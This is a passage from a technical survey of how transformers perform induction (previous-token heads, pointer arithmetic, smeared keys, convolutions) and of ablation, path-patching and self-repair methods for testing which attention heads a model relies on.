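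Sanford and colleagues' theorem applies only to models that are right on every input, but a standard argument from information theory extends it to models that make some errors. If Alice's bits and Bob's number are random and Bob has to be right only 90% of the time, Alice must still send about $0.53k$ bits, so the minimum size falls by only about half. This result applies to texts built like the one in the table. In ordinary text, a model can predict many repeated phrases from general statistics of the language, without finding the earlier occurrence, and the bound does not limit how often such predictions are right.

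*Phase Space Attention* (2026) gives an average-case result for a single head on random texts of $T$ tokens in which exactly one earlier position follows a copy of the current token. If the head's keys never combine two neighbouring positions, the chance that it attends most to the correct position is at most $1/(T-2)$, or about 1% for 100 tokens. That is barely better than picking one of the $T-1$ earlier positions at random. The small advantage comes from excluding the position that holds the earlier copy of the current token. The result concerns where a head attends, so it doesn't rule out the one-layer design that averages the whole text.

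Later papers often drop these conditions. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites Sanford and colleagues for a proof that one transformer layer cannot implement induction heads, but does not mention the condition on size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) applies the argument about a single head to the whole task, stating that two layers are necessary because B and the second A share no information at first.

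### Two layers without a previous-token head

Even where the theorem requires a second layer, it puts no condition on what the first layer does. Published constructions usually put a previous-token head there. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that two layers with one head each can predict the next token from how often each token has followed the current one earlier in the text. In that construction, the first head attends to the previous token. The proof shows that this design is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

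Rajaraman and colleagues corrected a mistake of this kind. They studied sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. The known two-layer constructions used $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each step back, and earlier experiments suggested that models with a single head per layer could not get beyond $k=1$. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained such models for longer, two-layer models learned sequences with $k$ up to 4, and three-layer models up to 8, the largest value tried. The earlier failures had therefore shown only what models learned in a shorter training run. They also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$.

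Pointer arithmetic is an alternative two-layer mechanism for induction. Researchers also call it Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's query instead of its keys. On the text D A B C A, where the model should predict B, it works as follows.

1. The residual stream at each position starts with the token's identity and its position, for example "A, position 2".
2. At position 5, the earlier head looks for other copies of the current token. It needs a penalty against attending to its own position, which also contains A. It attends to position 2 and copies that position's number, not its token, so the residual stream at position 5 now also contains "earlier copy at 2".
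3. The later head turns this record into a query for position 3, one place further on.
4. Position 3 has the matching key, so the head attends there and copies B.

The third step sounds like arithmetic that an attention head can't do, but with a suitable code for positions it takes only one matrix. Suppose that the model represents position $s$ by the point $u_s = (\cos \omega s, \sin \omega s)$ on a circle. Adding one to the position then means rotating the point by the angle $\omega$:

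$$R\,u_s = u_{s+1}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix}$$

The same matrix $R$ works for every position, so it can be part of the later head's query weights. If the key at position $j$ is $u_j$, its match with the query is $\cos(\omega(s+1-j))$, which is highest at $j = s+1$. Positions on a single circle eventually repeat, so a model would combine several circles with different angles.

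| | Circuit with a previous-token head | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier head attends | from each token to the one before it | from the current token to its earlier copy |
| What it records | the preceding token's identity | the earlier copy's position |
| Where it records this | at the position that the later head should find | at the current position |
| The later head | finds the record that matches the current token | finds the position after the recorded one |

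Both algorithms involve a match and a shift by one place, but in opposite orders. With pointer arithmetic, the position that holds B never receives information about A. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* claims that a token must receive information about its predecessor before an induction mechanism can output it. That is true of the circuit with a previous-token head but not of pointer arithmetic.

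*Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of the circuit, reports that pointer arithmetic seems to form less easily in training, because the model has to move positions between tokens and calculate with them. It gives no measurements and attributes much of the difference to architecture. Some models add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so a head's values contain no positions to copy and the model can't carry out the second step. Such a model might still work out positions for itself and put them in the residual stream, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that models form induction heads this way.

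The small attention-only models in which researchers first described induction heads kept positions out of the residual stream. This design largely ruled out pointer arithmetic, so finding a previous-token head in them is weak evidence about a model such as GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to the residual stream. Many current models use rotary encodings, which also leave positions out of the residual stream, so the previous-token circuit has fewer plausible alternatives in those models.

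### Giving the keys the previous token directly

If a one-layer model lacks only information about the preceding token, supplying it should be enough to make induction possible. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture, which they call smeared keys. Each head $h$ gets one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of the ordinary keys at positions $j$ and $j-1$:

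$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha^h$ into a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the head is an ordinary one. At 0 each position takes the key of the position before it, except the first, which keeps its own. If the weight is 0 and the text is a start marker followed by A B C A, B's position holds A's key, so a query for A matches there. The values don't move, so the head copies B. A single layer can now do what otherwise takes two, without any head attending to the previous token. The proof of the lower bound doesn't apply, because the keys at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's tokens.

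Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads drive in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Only models with two or more layers improve abruptly on this measure early in training. They considered this weak evidence, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. Changing only the keys is a better test. If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the abrupt improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier than before. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time.

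The results matched the first account. With smeared keys, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in models with two or more layers than it did with ordinary keys. Olsson and colleagues infer that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. They add that other mechanisms may contribute in larger models, and that the mechanism could change later in training. They rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

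The one-layer result matters most for the claim that induction requires a previous-token head. The modified model had no earlier layer, yet it gained an ability that ordinary one-layer models lack. The change in loss doesn't prove that the gain came from induction, because keys that describe two neighbouring tokens could also, for example, help a head recognise common word pairs. But the simplest reading is that the ordinary one-layer model lacked information about the preceding token, and that it didn't matter which part of the model supplied it.

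### Convolutions that replace the earlier head

Smearing the keys is a simple case of a convolution, an operation that mixes the vector at each position with those just before it, using weights that don't depend on the text. Several newer architectures contain short convolutions as standard parts. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, examined whether these do the job of a previous-token head. They trained small models on associative recall, in which a text lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys. After A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the model should output 3. (These keys and values are tokens, not the vectors inside an attention head.)

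The comparison included a transformer, Mamba, and Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute. Mamba is a state space model, which reads the text in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. It applies a short convolution before each state update. Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the text with another token, which made the models fail. They then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second layer and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

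| Largest models tested | Intact text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

In the transformer and in Based, information about the key had reached the value's position by the start of the second layer, as in the induction circuit. Based does this step with a convolution rather than a previous-token head. In Mamba, the first layer had already carried the answer to the end of the text. Arora and colleagues found that the convolution inside that layer usually copied information about the key to the start of the next pair, one token past the value. They still count this as induction, because the model first associates the key with its value and then retrieves that value.

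Changing the convolution's width gives more direct evidence that it supplies the previous token. Mamba failed to learn the task with a width of 1, which covers only the current token, but its accuracy jumped with a width of 2, which also covers the previous one. Based also failed when its convolution had a width below 2. However, a short convolution is not sufficient, since the Hyena architecture also has one and did badly.

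Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Based need short convolutions for associative recall, because models without them did not learn the task. This does not prove that such models could not perform it. In a harder task, where related tokens need not be neighbours, Mamba without convolutions still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the activation at the value's position now recovered most of its performance, so it had learned a two-layer induction mechanism much like the transformer's. Mamba can evidently build such a mechanism without convolutions, so its failure on the simpler task may be a failure of training. All of these models were small and trained on artificial data, but they are counterexamples to the claim that induction requires a previous-token head.

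Induction requires information about which token precedes which. A previous-token head, a head that attends to the last several tokens, a smeared key or a convolution can put that information in the keys. Pointer arithmetic gets it from the positions instead. A standard transformer of modest size needs at least two attention layers to perform induction on long texts, so some earlier head must take part, but it need not attend to the previous token.

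## Removing a head and cutting a connection

A transformer could perform induction without a previous-token head, but a trained model that has one may still depend on it. Researchers can test this by disabling the head and checking whether the model still continues repeated sequences. The result depends partly on what they replace the head's output with. Even a large effect doesn't show that the induction head depends on the previous-token head, because the effect could come through other components that read the same output.

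### What to put in the head's place

A head's output on a text $x$ is the sum of its average over some reference set of texts and its deviation from that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling ablation substitutes $h(x')$, the head's output on another text chosen at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, substitutes the constant that does the least damage:

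$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M(x;\, h \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; h \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction when the head's output is set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant $a$ by gradient descent.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
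| Zero | $0$ | How much worse is the model if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Does the model need the head's output to vary between texts? |
| Resampling | $h(x')$ | How much worse is the model if the head describes a different text? |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | How well could the model do without any information from the head about this text? |

In the text A B C A, the previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at B's position. Zero ablation leaves no record there. Mean ablation leaves a blend of records for many tokens, which matches every query weakly. Resampling leaves a specific record that is usually false, such as "preceded by D". If resampling also puts "preceded by A" at C's position, the induction head will attend there and make the model more likely to predict C. The model then makes a mistake because it received false information, not only because it lost true information.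 Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading information "spoofing".

Spoofing also includes cases where ablation gives later components a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose a head outputs a value between 9 and 11 on every text, and a later neuron is inactive whenever that value is above 5. Replacing the value with zero activates the neuron for the first time, which may disrupt the prediction even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no useful information. Replacing it with the mean, 10, keeps the neuron inactive. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses mean ablation for this reason, after zero ablation gave noisy results. But the mean can also be a value the head never outputs, such as 0 for a head that outputs 1 and −1 equally often.

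Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences with two names from *Interpretability in the Wild*. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements contains information about the particular text, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component is unrelated to the information it carried.

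The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These figures measure agreement with counterfactual ablation, which is not a ground truth, so they don't establish which method is right. Optimal ablation also has a weakness, because researchers fit its constant to the test texts. If the correct continuation were B in every text, the constant alone could make the model predict B.

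The choice of ablation method can reverse a finding. A small 2026 experiment on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B studied an induction-like feature, a direction in the residual stream that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. These figures may not generalise, because the experiment covered only one model and did not try resampling. The mean-ablation result also does not show that the head plays no role. The mean came from the same texts as the test, all of which contained a repetition, so it may have preserved part of a signal that the head sends whenever something repeats. *Interpretability in the Wild* guards against this by averaging over sentences with three different names, in which no name repeats.

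Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41% with zeros and 36% with means. But in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies heads that emerge when models learn to reason, mean ablation didn't distinguish these heads from a comparison group. Ablating either group lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore relies on zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

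The replacement text also determines which information a test removes. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, which the model usually follows with another number. When they added noise to the number in the input to head 5.6 or head 6.1, the probability of a numerical completion fell from 88% to 82.5% or 84%, respectively. When they replaced the number with a different one instead, the probability stayed at 88%. These heads may help the model recognise that there is a number, but they probably don't track its value. Using noise alone would have made them look important for the value.

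### Controls for general damage

Removing enough heads will harm almost any ability, so researchers need to compare the harm with that from removing other heads. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict sequences of random tokens with repeating patterns. Zeroing every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely damaged the largest. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the number of missing heads can't explain the damage.

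The effect might still come from where the heads are, since some layers matter more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) addresses this with a control that removes the same number of other heads from each layer.

Removing random heads isn't always a neutral baseline. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability each model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 induction heads generally reduced this probability where it had been high, but removing 100 random heads raised it in seven of the eight models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the random heads normally compete with induction. If so, comparing against the random control would overstate the effect of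 removing induction heads from the intact model, so papers should report comparisons with both the intact model and the random control.

A well-matched control doesn't help if the code ablates the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's final output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so the slice contains a little of each. The correct method zeroes one head's values before the mixing. Huang tried both methods on GPT-2 small, with a task that shows a four-word sequence, repeats its first three words and asks for the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

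Huang used the correct method, picking the five most important heads on half of the examples and testing them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads matched by layer. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five did. But the evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a larger planned rerun ($p = 0.274$).

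Huang's five heads are all in layers 0, 1 and 11. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) and two previous-token heads in the same model, but none of these four are among Huang's five, possibly because the earliest heads supply information that almost everything else in the model uses. Heads can apparently pass strict controls on a copying task without being part of the mechanism researchers had in mind.

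A random control can't detect this problem, because most random heads are not generally important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a more demanding comparison. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and first measured each circuit's necessity against a random set of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random set removed}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

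Most circuits of attention heads and MLP layers did well on this score. Li and Subramani then removed the circuits for the other tasks instead. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit had an effect only 0.7 percentage points larger than removing another task's circuit. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their components, especially MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but varied greatly between examples of the same task.

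Measuring other abilities after an ablation is a direct way to check for broader damage to the model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five mathematics heads lowered general performance by only 1%. The same check would help when ablating a previous-token head. If the model also gets much worse at predicting text without repetitions, its failure at induction may be a side effect of broader damage.

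### Why the head's removal does not identify the connection

Suppose removing a previous-token head destroys induction, and the result passes all these checks. The head could be affecting the induction head's keys, as the induction circuit requires, or its queries or values. It could also be influencing other heads or changing the logits directly.

Saanum and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to interpret a single removal. They zeroed head 13-4 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which attends to the previous token, and observed induction head 14-3 in the next layer. In their sequences, the same token is followed by different tokens in different contexts, so a good induction head must choose the right earlier occurrence. After the ablation, head 14-3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the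 one from the right context.

If head 13-4 had been the only source of the records "preceded by A", head 14-3 should have lost its targets altogether. Another head may also have supplied the records, or compensated for the loss. Saanum and colleagues conclude that heads like 13-4 help gather information about the wider context. The experiment can't show whether this information reached head 14-3 through its keys or its queries, because both determine where it attends.

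To separate the routes, let $h$ be the previous-token head's output on the original text and $h'$ its output on another text. The logit for B depends on $h$ through the induction head's keys $k$, queries $q$ and values $v$, and through all remaining routes $r$:

$$Y = F\big(k(h),\, q(h),\, v(h),\, r(h)\big)$$

Replacing the head's output everywhere gives its total effect:

$$\text{TE} = F\big(k(h), q(h), v(h), r(h)\big) - F\big(k(h'), q(h'), v(h'), r(h')\big)$$

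The path-specific effect through the keys changes only what the keys receive:

$$\text{PSE}_K = F\big(k(h), q(h), v(h), r(h)\big) - F\big(k(h'), q(h), v(h), r(h)\big)$$

For a numerical example, suppose B's logit is $Y = a\,s + r$, where $a$ is the induction head's attention to B's position, $s$ is how much the value copied from that position would raise B's logit at full attention, and $r$ is now the contribution of the remaining routes. The queries don't depend on the previous-token head in this example.

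| Where the other text's output goes | $a$ | $s$ | $r$ | Logit for B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | |
| Everywhere | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Keys only | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Values only | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Remaining routes only | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The total effect is 9, but the effect through the keys is 6. The effects of the three routes add up to 12, more than the total, because the routes interact: a change in the copied value matters less once the head has stopped attending to it. In a second model, the replacement might leave $a$ and $s$ unchanged and lower $r$ from 2 to −7. Replacing the whole output would then give the same total effect of 9 in both models, even though none of the effect in the second runs through the keys.

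### Path patching the keys, queries and values

Path patching measures the effect of one route at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced a version with four runs of the model, which works as follows for the keys:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the output of every attention head.
2. Do the same on the other text.
3. Run the original text again, but give the previous-token head its output from the other text and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the keys that the induction head would compute from this input.
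4. Run the original text once more, insert only these keys, let everything after them respond, and measure the change in the prediction.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks routes that pass through them. The MLP layers can still change, so the measured effect includes routes through those layers. Repeating the procedure with queries or values measures the effect through each of those inputs.

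In GPT-2 small, on sentences with two names, this procedure identified two main heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that support the correct answer through the induction heads' keys. Both attend mainly to the previous token and had the model's highest previous-token scores on random text. No head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries. This is evidence for the induction circuit, because pointer arithmetic, which GPT-2's position embeddings make possible, would need such an effect. However, the test covered only one kind of sentence, and patching heads one at a time could miss a pointer that several heads supply together.

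Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed the procedure. Instead of cutting one route, they kept only the routes that a hypothesis names and fed all other routes into the induction heads from a random text. They scored each hypothesis by

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_H - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_0 - L|}$$

where $L$ is the intact model's loss on a token, $L_H$ is the loss when only the named routes carry the original text, and $L_0$ is the loss when every route through the induction heads carries the random text.

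Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads, using 100,000 passages of web text. When the keys depended only on the previous-token head, with queries and values left intact, the score was 53%. Restricting only the queries to the current token's embedding gave 49%, and doing the same for only the values gave 64%. With all three restrictions at once, as in the textbook circuit, the score was only 28%. They then added routes step by step.

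| Routes into the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 28.2% |
| The relevant tokens, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Up to three recent tokens for keys and queries | 55.2% |
| Also the identity of the token to be copied, in one head's keys | 73.5% |

In the third row, the induction heads can match several tokens at once, using another first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens. The last row accounts for one of the two induction heads also copying words that tend to recur, whether or not the current word has appeared before.

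The 53% measures how much the previous-token head can do when the keys receive nothing else from the original text, whereas cutting the connection measures how much the model loses without it. A high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, so the 53% doesn't mean that the head is half necessary. It is evidence against the claim that the previous-token head is the keys' only important source on ordinary text.

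### Pattern-preserving ablation

A cruder way to separate the routes is to ablate a head while forcing all later heads to attend where they did in the intact model. Olsson and colleagues used this method, which they call a pattern-preserving ablation, in their work on in-context learning. Researchers save the attention patterns from a normal run, then remove the head in a second run, in which later heads compute new values but use the saved patterns.

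Once the attention patterns are fixed, each head's output is a linear function of its input. In an attention-only model, ablating a head therefore subtracts from the logits every term that contains that head. Fixing the patterns makes a head's contribution much easier to calculate, but it leaves out any effect the head has on where later heads attend.

A previous-token head's most important effect is on where the induction head attends. In an ideal induction circuit, a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head would have no effect on induction, because the induction head would still attend to B and copy it. Researchers who ran only this test would conclude that the previous-token head doesn't matter. In the numerical example, the ablation keeps $a$ at 1 while $s$ falls to 4 and $r$ to 0, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 9. The difference of 3 is evidence of an effect through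 attention, but it understates the path-specific effect of 6 because it is measured with the copied value already weakened.

Researchers can also block a head's attention pattern without removing the head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking the induction pattern of the top 1% of induction heads in InternLM2-20B reduced performance to within 4.1% of the level after removing the heads entirely. This supports the claim that the heads help by attending in this way, but doesn't show which earlier head makes the pattern possible.

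### What positive and null results establish

If removing a previous-token head stops induction under several kinds of ablation, while matched controls and other abilities show little change, the trained model depends on that head for the tested texts. If cutting only the connection to the induction head's keys also stops induction, the induction head uses the previous-token head's output in its keys. Neither result shows that the task requires such a head, that no other head feeds the keys, or that the keys use the previous token's identity rather than something else in that output. Moving the information "preceded by A" to a new position tests the last point.

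A null result is harder to interpret because mean ablation may preserve the information that matters, another head may take over, or the metric may hide a real effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its accuracy. If an ablation raises the loss on some texts and lowers it on others, the average may not change, which is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average absolute differences.

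A model could decide by majority vote among several identical components. If five components agree, removing one doesn't change the decision, even though the model uses all five. So if removing one previous-token head has no effect, this shows only that the model can do without it on these texts, not that the model doesn't use it.

A null result for the connection to the keys is more informative if the induction head loses its target when researchers patch the contributions of all earlier heads at once. In that case, the keys carry information the induction head needs, and this previous-token head is not their only source of it.

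## Redundant heads and self-repair

Removing a head that the model uses may have no effect for two reasons. One is parallel redundancy, as in the majority vote, where several parts already do the same job before the removal. The other is self-repair, where a later part changes its behaviour after the removal.

### One null result, three possible models

Suppose a model has two previous-token heads in different layers, and an induction head in a later layer reads from both. On the text A B C A, the induction head finds B as long as B's position holds the record "preceded by A" with a strength of at least 1. With parallel redundancy, both previous-token heads write a record of strength 1. With self-repair, the later one writes only what is missing, so if the earlier head's record has strength $r$, the later head writes $1-r$. It is also possible that only the later head writes the record.

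| | Parallel redundancy | Self-repair | Earlier head plays no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths in the intact model (earlier, later) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Remove the earlier head | finds B | finds B | finds B |
| Remove the later head | finds B | finds B | loses B |
| Remove both | loses B | loses B | loses B |
| Remove the earlier head and freeze the later head's output | finds B | loses B | finds B |

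Removing the earlier head gives the same null result in all three models. Comparing the effect of removing only the later head with that of removing both shows whether the earlier head can perform the task. Only the test in the last row, which freezes the output, distinguishes parallel redundancy from self-repair.

Philosophers of causation call these two situations overdetermination and preemption. Two stones overdetermine a window's breaking if they hit it together and each is hard enough to break it. If one stone breaks the window and another flies through the empty frame a moment later, the first preempts the second. In both cases, the window would still have broken without either one of the stones, so removing one stone doesn't identify the cause. Removing a single head fails for the same reason. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017)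 defines both concepts with structural equations, which give each variable's value as a function of others. The rule that the later head writes $1-r$ is an equation of this kind.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues suggest in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation could help assign responsibility in such networks. One of Halpern's definitions lets the analyst hold other variables at the values they actually took while changing the suspected cause. In the self-repairing model, the earlier head counts as a cause when the later head is held at 0. In the redundant model, neither head passes this test alone, so the pair counts as the cause and each head as part of it.

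*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, so ablation methods probably miss more components than researchers expect. Part of its evidence is that engineers can prune networks without losing much performance. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because pruning may also remove parts that never did anything useful.

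### Eight induction heads in one layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of parallel redundancy in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are images of handwritten characters and 0 and 1 are labels randomly reassigned for each sequence. The model has to find the earlier copy of the last image and give its label. It reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

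All eight heads in the second layer behaved at least a little like induction heads. Removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head barely changed it. (Elsewhere the paper gives the accuracy without Head 3 as around 98%, which would make the drop nearer 2%.) Singh and colleagues also tried keeping one head and removing the other seven. Head 3 alone got about 98% of the sequences right, and Head 2 alone got 75%. So either Head 3 alone or the other seven heads together can nearly solve the task.

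This can't be self-repair, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output. Removing one therefore can't change what the others output, and a head kept alone outputs what it would in the intact model. The heads' contributions accumulate. As Singh and colleagues switched on heads one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss kept falling, whether or not they included Head 3.

The first layer's previous-token heads are Heads 1, 2 and 5. To see which induction heads each one guides, Singh and colleagues held the second layer's values at their normal state, so that removing heads could affect only its attention. When they removed one previous-token head at a time, only Head 2 seemed to matter much. When they kept a single head in each layer, each previous-token head raised at least one induction head above 50%, and the best pair reached 90%. Head 2 could guide three induction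 heads, Head 5 two and Head 1 one. The strongest induction head could work with any of the previous-token heads.

Singh and colleagues describe this wiring as many-to-many, and they warn that relying on knock-outs alone can lead researchers to dismiss parts that do perform the function. In their model, an induction head can need a record of the previous token without depending on any particular previous-token head. The model is tiny and its task artificial, although the strongest heads could again mostly solve the task alone in models with five different initialisations. Singh and colleagues also intervened during training, which tests a different sense of "necessary".

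### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair comes from the circuit of 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", earlier heads detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it. Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

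Removing all three name movers reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, although the researchers had expected it to break the circuit. With these heads removed, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and selected the eight strongest as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

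Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in their own set-up in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Parallel redundancy would also produce such an excess. But they then removed the name movers while freezing the heads that their method had identified as backups, and the model did much worse than when those heads could respond. This indicates self-repair, as in the last row of the table above.

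*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers. These heads normally push down the name that the name movers promote, and they push less when there is less to suppress. The backup heads instead start copying the right name. "Backup" describes their role only on this task, because on more varied text some of them copy names even when the regular name movers are intact.

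### Measuring self-repair

To put a number on self-repair, researchers compare two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit, with all other components held at their original outputs. The total effect also includes the responses of everything downstream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

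where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

McGrath and colleagues had made a similar comparison for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer in turn by resampling its output. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the predicted token, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the response tracked the damage most closely, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

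*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and identified two contributors:

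- **Normalisation.** Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and the division then enlarges what is left. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of the tested tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda call this only a rough guide.
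- **Erasure neurons.** Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair.

Repair through normalisation is a by-product of the ablation rather than a backup mechanism. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be uninteresting effects of putting the model into a state that never occurred in training. More speculatively, they suggest that each layer improves a running prediction of the next token. Several heads could then do the same job, and a later head would do it if the earlier ones had not.

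Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, but they call this observation anecdotal. Their formula would be a poor way to check it for a previous-token head, which has little direct effect to repair because it works mostly through later heads. A better test would ablate the previous-token head and measure the induction head's attention to its target, once with the other heads frozen and once with them allowed to change.

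### Dormant backup or standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in transformers mostly occurs because a downstream component already counteracts the signal in the intact model, and an ablation merely reduces this opposition. In pre-emption, by contrast, the backup does nothing until the main cause fails.

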